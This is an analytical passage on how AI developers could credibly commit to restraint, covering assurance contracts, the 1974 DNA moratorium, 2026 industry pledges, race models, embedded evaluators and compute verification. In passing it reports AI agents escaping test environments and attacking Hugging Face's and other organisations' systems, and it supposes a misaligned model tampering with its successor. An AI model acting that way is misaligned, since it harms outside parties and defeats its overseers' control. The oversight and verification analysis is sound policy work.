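A developer that promises restraint unconditionally may end up being the only one to show it. It can avoid this by promising restraint only once enough others have made the same promise. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use it when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose five developers are considering a slowdown. Holding back takes 4 from a developer's own payoff and adds 2 to every developer's payoff, including its own. A developer that holds back therefore ends up 2 worse off than if it had raced, whatever the others do. If all five hold back, each gets 5 × 2 − 4 = 6, and if all race, each gets nothing, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each can sign a binding pledge to hold back, which takes effect only if a set number of them sign.

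| Signatures needed | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | (no outsiders) |

The payoffs assume that exactly the required number sign. In every row, a developer whose signature completes that number gains by signing, because otherwise everyone races and gets nothing. With a threshold of five, no developer can be worse off by signing, and none can benefit from the others' restraint without taking part. With a threshold of three, each developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, so they are back in something like a game of chicken, each waiting for the others to sign.

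Requiring every developer to sign also has a drawback, because it gives each one a veto. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing for reasons of its own, such as pressure from its government, all five will sign only 59 per cent of the time, while at least four would be willing to sign 92 per cent of the time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

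Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract (1998) gives people a reason to sign even if they doubt that others will. If too few sign, a sponsor pays a bonus to those who did. With a threshold of five signatories and a bonus of half a point, a developer gains by signing whether the contract succeeds or fails. If everyone reasons this way, the contract succeeds and the sponsor pays nothing.

None of this makes a signatory keep its word. Once all five have signed, a developer that secretly races saves 4 and loses 2, so it comes out 2 ahead unless the penalty for breaking the pledge is greater than 2. The Free State Project, an American libertarian movement, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the pledge reaching 20,000 signatures. It reached that target in February 2016, but by its own count only about 6,200 participants had moved by May 2022. If the developers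 are in a stag hunt, the pledge could work without a penalty, because no signatory would gain by leaving while the others stayed.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists carried out the best-known voluntary moratorium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a relative of human gut bacteria. Colleagues feared that the bacteria could escape and spread cancer. By 1973, new techniques had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

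In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They recommended ending it for most experiments and matching the precautions to the estimated danger, with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made this approach a condition of its grants, and it relaxed the rules as researchers found less danger than they had feared. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had universally observed the moratorium.

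The researchers had reasons beyond conscience to comply with the moratorium. It lasted seven months and covered a short list of experiments that any biologist could recognise. Since competitors were waiting too, few people risked losing credit for a discovery. A scientist who broke the moratorium could gain little without publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach to colleagues and public funders. The pledge did not depend on a minimum number of signatures, and did not need to, because each laboratory had so little at stake.

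Competition soon strained the rules that followed. Genentech, a pioneer in the commercial use of the technique, opened in 1976, and several groups were trying to clone the insulin gene. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, inserted DNA into bacteria using a carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the incident only months later.

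AI developers lack most of the advantages that Berg's colleagues had. They can lose revenue, staff and investors if they delay for several months. They can sell access to a model without publishing how they trained it, so a secret breach could be profitable. No single funder can cut them off. A biologist could leave out the one dangerous gene, whereas a training run that improves a model's programming may also improve its hacking. And the biologists knew from decades of work with disease-causing microbes how to contain bacteria, so they could specify the conditions for ending the moratorium. Berg concluded in 2008 that scientists have to act early, because it is too late once company researchers dominate a field.

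The first large call for an AI moratorium came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but most had no training runs to stop, and no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

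### What employees can promise

AI company employees have more influence over training runs than most signatories of the 2023 letter had. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, some of them issued an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter cannot bind an employer, but it can turn an opinion that many researchers hold privately into common knowledge among them, which makes it safer for the next person to object to a release. It also shows executives that they could lose staff if they race.

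Employees can put strong pressure on an AI developer. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. The threat was specific, everyone could see how many had signed, and Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. Employees who wanted a slower pace would find it harder to make such a threat, because they would need an employer that wasn't racing and their replacements might care less about safety.

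### How company pledges compare

Rivals can rely more on a company's pledge if it states exactly what the company will do, if others can see whether the company does it, and if the company would suffer for breaking it. Making the pledge conditional on rivals doing the same protects the company from being the only one to keep it.

| Pledge | Specific | Conditional | Observable | Costly to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
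| DNA moratorium, 1974 | Yes | No | Yes, through publication | Yes, in reputation and probably grants |
| White House commitments, 2023 | In part | No | In part | Hardly |
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | Fairly | No | In part | Hardly, as Anthropic could rewrite it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | On publishing a policy, not on the limits in it | No | Publication yes, restraint hardly | Hardly |
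| White House accord, 2026 | On who oversees, not on how much risk | No | Appointments yes, findings perhaps not | No legal penalty |
| Paris call, 2026 | Mostly not | No | Only if companies publish results | No stated sanctions |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises made to the Biden White House from July 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores don't measure conduct directly, because a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero. This matters less to rivals than it might seem, though, because a promise kept in secret gives them no reason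 to trust the company that made it.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set out the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. By March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. The deadline gave outsiders something definite to check, and most signatories produced a document. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own limits and largely judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore keep to the letter of the commitment without ever slowing down.

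### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

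Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were rushing ahead. A company that did so would be in the position of the developer in the five-developer example that gives up 4 to gain 2.

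Critics of the change included Chris Painter of METR, who told *Time* it was further evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A pledge is useful to rivals only if the company keeps it even when doing so could harm its business. Anthropic dropped this one when it judged that keeping it could do that, so rivals now have a reason to discount its future promises.

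The new condition protects Anthropic from falling behind, but it isn't an assurance contract, because a rival can't get Anthropic to pause by signing a matching pledge. The rival would have to let Anthropic get well ahead and then trust it to stop. A company about level with its competitors, as Amodei says the leading American ones usually are, would seldom have to pause. Anthropic's six-week delay in November went beyond what this condition clearly required, which suggests that its restraint depends more on its leaders' judgement than on its written policy.

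### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

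The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it independently, and a committee of independent board members is to receive both sets of reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. Two companies could therefore each pass their own audit but fail the other's, and neither would learn much about how their safeguards compare. The companies are to meet regularly to work out shared standards.

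On 3 December the administration and the companies added dates to the accord. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will stand out against five competitors that made the same public promise.

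The accord's main strength is that all five of the best-known American developers signed it, so none of them has to fear being the only one to pay for an auditor. But an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, and a company can meet all these deadlines while racing. The accord doesn't limit speed or set a level of risk or capability at which a company has to stop. As a first step in Osgood's sense, it is easy to verify, but in Kydd's terms, signing it requires far too little sacrifice to distinguish a developer willing to cooperate from one determined to race.

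### Who signed the Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some of whom joined by video. It ended with a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. Reports differ about who signed it.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society groups and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first to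 endorse the declaration.

Japan did not sign, although Prime Minister Takaichi took part online, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Her government's spokesman said the next day that it was too early to prejudge any particular approach. The Dutch list of governments probably records which leaders attended, because apart from France, the host, it names the same eight countries whose heads of state or government took part according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) and BetaKit both give the Canadian totals of six governments and ten companies. Britain or Sierra Leone could have joined later, as the call remained open, but only the Dutch page names them as signatories. Libnanews (2026) mentions seven companies, the number whose executives attended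 according to ABC Color.

The text also differs between versions. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification. A public pledge is supposed to make it common knowledge who has promised what, but someone who relied on the Dutch page would expect Japan to take part, and someone who relied on the Canadian page might not know that verification was on the agenda.

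Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary attended. Among the leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the accord and the Paris call, and xAI is on neither list. Because the ceremony was public, it also made it widely known that Google and Meta had made no promise.

The developers' most definite promise in Paris was to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Such mechanisms would be useful after the attack on Hugging Face, and an evaluator inside the company could test them. The other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without changing anything. On incidents, the signatories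 recognise the value of better reporting and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this applies only where such standards exist.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the call lacks enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to its contents but told Global News that voluntary commitments fail without regulators to follow them up, "because it hasn't worked before". The compliance figures for 2023 partly support him, since a score of 52 per cent is poor but shows some compliance. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could improve on that record, because missing results would be as visible as bad ones.

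### The pledge that companies have not made

Developers keep saying that they would be more careful if their rivals were, yet none of the joint pledges above is set to take effect once enough developers sign. Individual companies had already made conditional promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival met that description. In 2025 it reserved the right to relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can defend that as realistic, but one careless release could then loosen standards at other companies.

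Amodei's proposed waiting period could be the basis for a better pledge. Each of the five leading American developers could promise to wait 60 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. The promise would take effect only once all five had signed, so a company would lose nothing by signing first. If Google refused, the others would carry on as before, and everyone would know that Google had not signed. The companies might need government approval under competition law, and Chinese developers would benefit from the agreement without being bound by it, so the promise should probably lapse after a fixed period unless the signatories renew it.

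The promise would also have to be more specific than "we would slow down if the others did". The signatories would have to define "much more capable" before they knew whose model would be the first to qualify. A company's own announcement wouldn't be enough to determine when the 60 days begin, so they would also need someone such as an embedded evaluator who can see when researchers start using a new model.

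## What rivals know about each other: disclosure, delay and verification

An outsider who can tell when a company's 60-day wait begins will also learn how good its new model is. Rivals have more reason to keep an agreement if they hear that the company is keeping it, but they may decide that they could win by skipping a few safety tests if they hear that it is only slightly ahead.

### How knowing a rival's capability can add to the danger

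*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the second reaction as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works equals its safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

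A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *E* if another team's AI works, where *E* is enmity. When *E* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins, so in equilibrium nobody takes precautions.

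Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows any team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that gives up 0.1 of its safety raises its chance of winning by about 0.05, which adds at most 0.05 to its expected payoff. But it also adds 0.1 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. It gains nothing overall, so both teams choose complete safety.

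If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes risks because it can only hope to beat another weak team. The winner is therefore dangerous only when both teams are weak.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't prompt the other team to try to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d*, its safety is *s*, and the enmity between the teams is *E*. To draw level, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth *s* − *d* to the laggard, and losing would be worth (1 − *E*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = *d*/*E*. With an enmity of 1, a leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while one at least 1 ahead takes no risk.

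Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, sharing information about capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. Two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, and closeness makes a race dangerous once everyone can see it. The third row, where enmity is low and capability matters little, is an exception. There, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above a third, but a team that can see it has a clear lead will be more careful.

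Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest teams could achieve it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. More teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams but 0.5 per cent with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

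The safest condition is no longer available to AI developers, because they test their own models constantly and anyone can compare the models their rivals have released. But they can still choose whether to reveal what they have built and not released.

### When luck also decides the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny cut in safety can decide a race between close rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A number *m*, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead brings victory. A state whose score is 0.25 higher wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 2, 82 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 20.

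They find that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees that it has little chance of winning. States that are close together cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, a small cut in safety gives a state little advantage, so the first effect is stronger. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if *m* is above about 6.

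Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, but they expect it to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it favoured speed and secrecy. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities will be safer early in the race than near its end.

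Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples fit the model. The United States hurried its satellite programme after Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most states that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, don't try to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up over the missile gap.

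The four cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. False boasts contributed as much as secrecy to the missile gap, so that case is better evidence for verifying claims than for publishing more of them.

In another of their results, both states invest less in safety if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, because some of the benefit of each one's caution goes to its rival. This applies directly to AI, where a developer can be dangerous without having won the race. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

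A state that knows it is behind may also be easier to reach an agreement with. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a laggard agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for other discoveries from the leader.

### Why secrecy rewards cheating

Fudenberg and Koh give a reason for more openness. They extend their model of racing and pacing by supposing that a company keeps a new AI model hidden for a time *L* before deploying it, when it starts to earn profits and create danger. Two firms start level with each other and with safety research, and one begins to race. Its rival sees nothing unusual for a time *L* and keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety research. Both firms then go at full speed, so the rival never catches up.

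The earlier numerical example shows how much this lead is worth. A firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own progress and falls at rate 1 with its rival's, safety advances at speed 0.5, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is 0.9. Count from the day the cheat deploys its first faster model. Until its rival's faster models appear, the cheat's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After discounting and allowing for the hazard, its expected value shrinks at 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. Once both are racing, profit grows at only 1, so its expected value shrinks at 2.9. Adding the two periods together, cheating is worth

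(1 − exp(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718 exp(−2.4*L*).

Continued pacing is worth 0.4.

| Time hidden, *L* | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

If the rival notices at once, cheating only starts an even race, and the developer that cheats would have done better by pacing. Cheating becomes the better choice if models stay hidden for more than about 0.61 units of time. At that threshold, the cheating developer's lead raises its profits about 36 per cent above those of an even race, enough to offset the danger of racing.

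This agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's general result. A hazard of 0.9 lies between the two cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, where pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. The longest lag that allows pacing grows with the hazard, from zero at 0.5 to about 0.09 at 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. Below 0.5, pacing is unsustainable even with a very short lag, and at 1 or above, it can be sustained with any lag. Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so openness doesn't guarantee pacing.

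If a unit of time is 30 years, as before, the limit of 0.61 units is 18 years, and hiding a model for a few months would do no harm. But on that scale a firm racing against a rival that stands still increases its profits by only 7 per cent a year, which is very slow for an AI company. If everything happened 30 times as fast, the limit would be about seven months, but the firm would be discounting the future at an implausible 300 per cent a year. The example is therefore better evidence that delay weakens restraint than it is of how much delay an agreement could tolerate.

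Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model is harmless. If a hidden model can cause a disaster during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests, a developer that cheats takes on risk before it earns any extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But it also exposes a rival that is still pacing to a danger the rival doesn't know about.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make firms less willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm that stops cannot start again and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year and each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational and not bound to race forever. If news takes more than 28 months on average, two rational firms can stop at the same moment. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each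 would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does. If it takes less than 7 months, a rational firm gains by stopping first because a rational rival will soon follow. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement to stop on a fixed date.

### Revealing position and revealing compliance

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but not how careful. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so none can reward a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can respond. Information about relative position can therefore be dangerous in a close race even when information about compliance helps.

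An agreement could let rivals check each other's compliance while learning little about how good each other's models are. Under a 60-day waiting rule, for example, an evaluator could report only whether anyone used the new model for capabilities research before day 60. By contrast, OpenAI's perplexity figures show rivals how fast its models are improving. Anyone who wants companies to be open will welcome that, but a company that learns it is just behind could respond by taking more risks.

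The separation can't be complete, because nobody can check a limit on capability without measuring capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader also has to see when its rival has caught up. Amodei believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Armstrong and colleagues would expect information about position to do the most harm when competitors are that close. But the companies can already study one another's released models, so withholding information about position would hide only recent progress.

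### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually examined a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the 1,200 or so agents involved ran on an internal research model. Apollo Research also points out that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor before anyone outside the company can test either of them. Some dangers lie in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the attack supports its case.

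As Fudenberg and Koh suggest, embedded evaluators could also shorten the lag in their model. A company could learn of a rival's breach as soon as the evaluators found it and made it public, instead of waiting for the rival to release an AI model.

Anthropic has gone furthest, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly like that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether METR thinks the removal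 was justified. Without that right, rivals couldn't tell whether Anthropic had removed anything from a report.

Six people can examine only part of what a frontier developer does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compares them unfavourably with the teams of examiners inside large banks. Random checks are better at exposing repeated cheating than a single breach. If evaluators check a random 5 per cent of training runs, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding a single forbidden run, but a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten. Tips from staff could improve these odds, and UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

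Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival that suspects Accenture of protecting a client will learn little from a favourable report. METR's independence is more convincing, and UA.News describes it as the only evaluator so far at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio still need permission to publish.

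OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four credible choices but says the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. An auditor can satisfy the accord with much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

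Because METR is present at both companies, it might be able to confirm that both are keeping to an agreement without telling either one the other's results. This would also reduce the risk of competitors exchanging commercial secrets.

### Incident reports

Incident reports warn developers about mistakes they might be about to make. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Tom's Guide reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face attack, and that METR was investigating Anthropic's case in October. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study whether the training conditions encouraged the behaviour. This would help outsiders judge whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem, which a company might prefer not to discuss.

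A company can report only the incidents it notices. One that reports few may be safe, inattentive or secretive, and one that looks hard for problems may seem more dangerous than a rival that doesn't. Rivals would also learn little from incident reports about how fast a developer is moving, since it can break a pacing agreement without causing an incident.

Some reporting is already mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Regulators see these reports first, and California exempts them from its public records law, so they do little to reassure competitors.

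### Records of computing use

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a change in research plans. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could check whether the record was true by repeating small parts of the training and comparing the results with the snapshots.

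Such a system would have to cover nearly all of a developer's chips. If a company left 10 per cent of its computing power unrecorded, it could use that share to repeat a three-month run on all its chips in 30 months. Inspectors could also miss progress from better algorithms, which let a company build a stronger model with the same amount of computing. They would struggle to enforce Amodei's waiting period with these records alone, because a model helping to design its successor may use chips in much the same way as one answering customers.

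Current rules rely on what developers themselves declare. Under the AI Act, a company has to notify the European Commission when it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Checking these declarations with special hardware is still mostly a research project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

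### Inspection between states

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways for one government to learn about another's AI projects, grouped by the access each requires. A state can use satellite images, energy data, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers without the other side's consent, but it needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Other methods depend on chips that report their location or activity.

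Monitoring without a developer's consent could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. An inspector inside the data centre could learn more, but might also learn how to build the model or steal its weights. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this difficulty has prevented many arms agreements, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose a state's military weaknesses. For AI, inspectors would need equipment that shows whether a developer has obeyed a rule and reveals almost nothing else. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

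By late 2026, inspection between states was still a proposal. Amodei's third step would require it, and Holland & Knight call that step the most distant and speculative of the three. The American and Chinese governments can photograph each other's data centres from space but have no agreed way of checking which models are being trained inside them.

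## Penalties and industry self-regulation

Detecting a breach deters a developer only if a penalty follows. In the earlier example with five developers, one that secretly breaks the agreement gains 2, so a penalty slightly above 2 would deter it if discovery were certain. If the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 40, which is nearly seven times what each developer gets when all five hold back.

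Someone also has to impose the penalty, and usually loses something by doing so. A company that stops sharing safety research with a cheat, for example, loses access to the cheat's research. A purely selfish company would leave the job to others, and if every company did that, nobody would carry out the threat.

### When people punish cheats

In experiments, people punish much more than selfish players would. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play 20 rounds of the game used to measure conditional cooperation, in which groups of four contribute tokens to a common project. In half the rounds, students saw what each of the others had contributed and could spend tokens on punishment points, each of which cut another member's income from that round by a tenth.

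In groups that stayed together, students contributed 38 per cent of their tokens when they couldn't punish and 85 per cent when they could. In groups that changed every round, the figures were 19 and 58 per cent. Punishers in the changing groups could hardly expect to benefit later from a target's better behaviour. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter ruled out that motive by ensuring that nobody met the same person twice. Of 240 students, 84 per cent still punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had contributed less than average. Fehr and Gächter think the reason was anger.

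Developers might not need anger to motivate them to punish a cheat. In the 2002 experiment, a punisher paid 1 to take 3 from another player. At that rate, one of the five developers could cancel a cheat's gain of 2 by spending about 0.7, and it would receive 2 in every later round if the cheat went back to restraint. Punishing is therefore worthwhile even for a single selfish developer, but each would prefer that another developer did it.

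Punishment also wastes money at first. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) found that groups able to punish earned less than other groups over 10 rounds but more over 50, because the threat alone eventually kept contributions high. A race to very capable AI might last only a few rounds, if a round is the release of a new generation of models.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested fines and discussion, separately and together, in groups that shared a resource they could overuse. The table shows the results for the version in which members could take a lot of the resource.

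| Arrangement | Share of the largest possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion only | 55% | 55% |
| One discussion, experimenters supply a system of fines | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, group chooses its own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Without an agreement, players fined each other so much that the group ended up poorer than it would have been without fines. Groups that talked and then chose a system of fines rarely needed to use it, because only 4 per cent of their choices broke the agreement. Groups that rejected fines broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. Few groups faced this choice, and those that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. Still, the results suggest that developers should agree on what counts as a breach before anyone threatens penalties.

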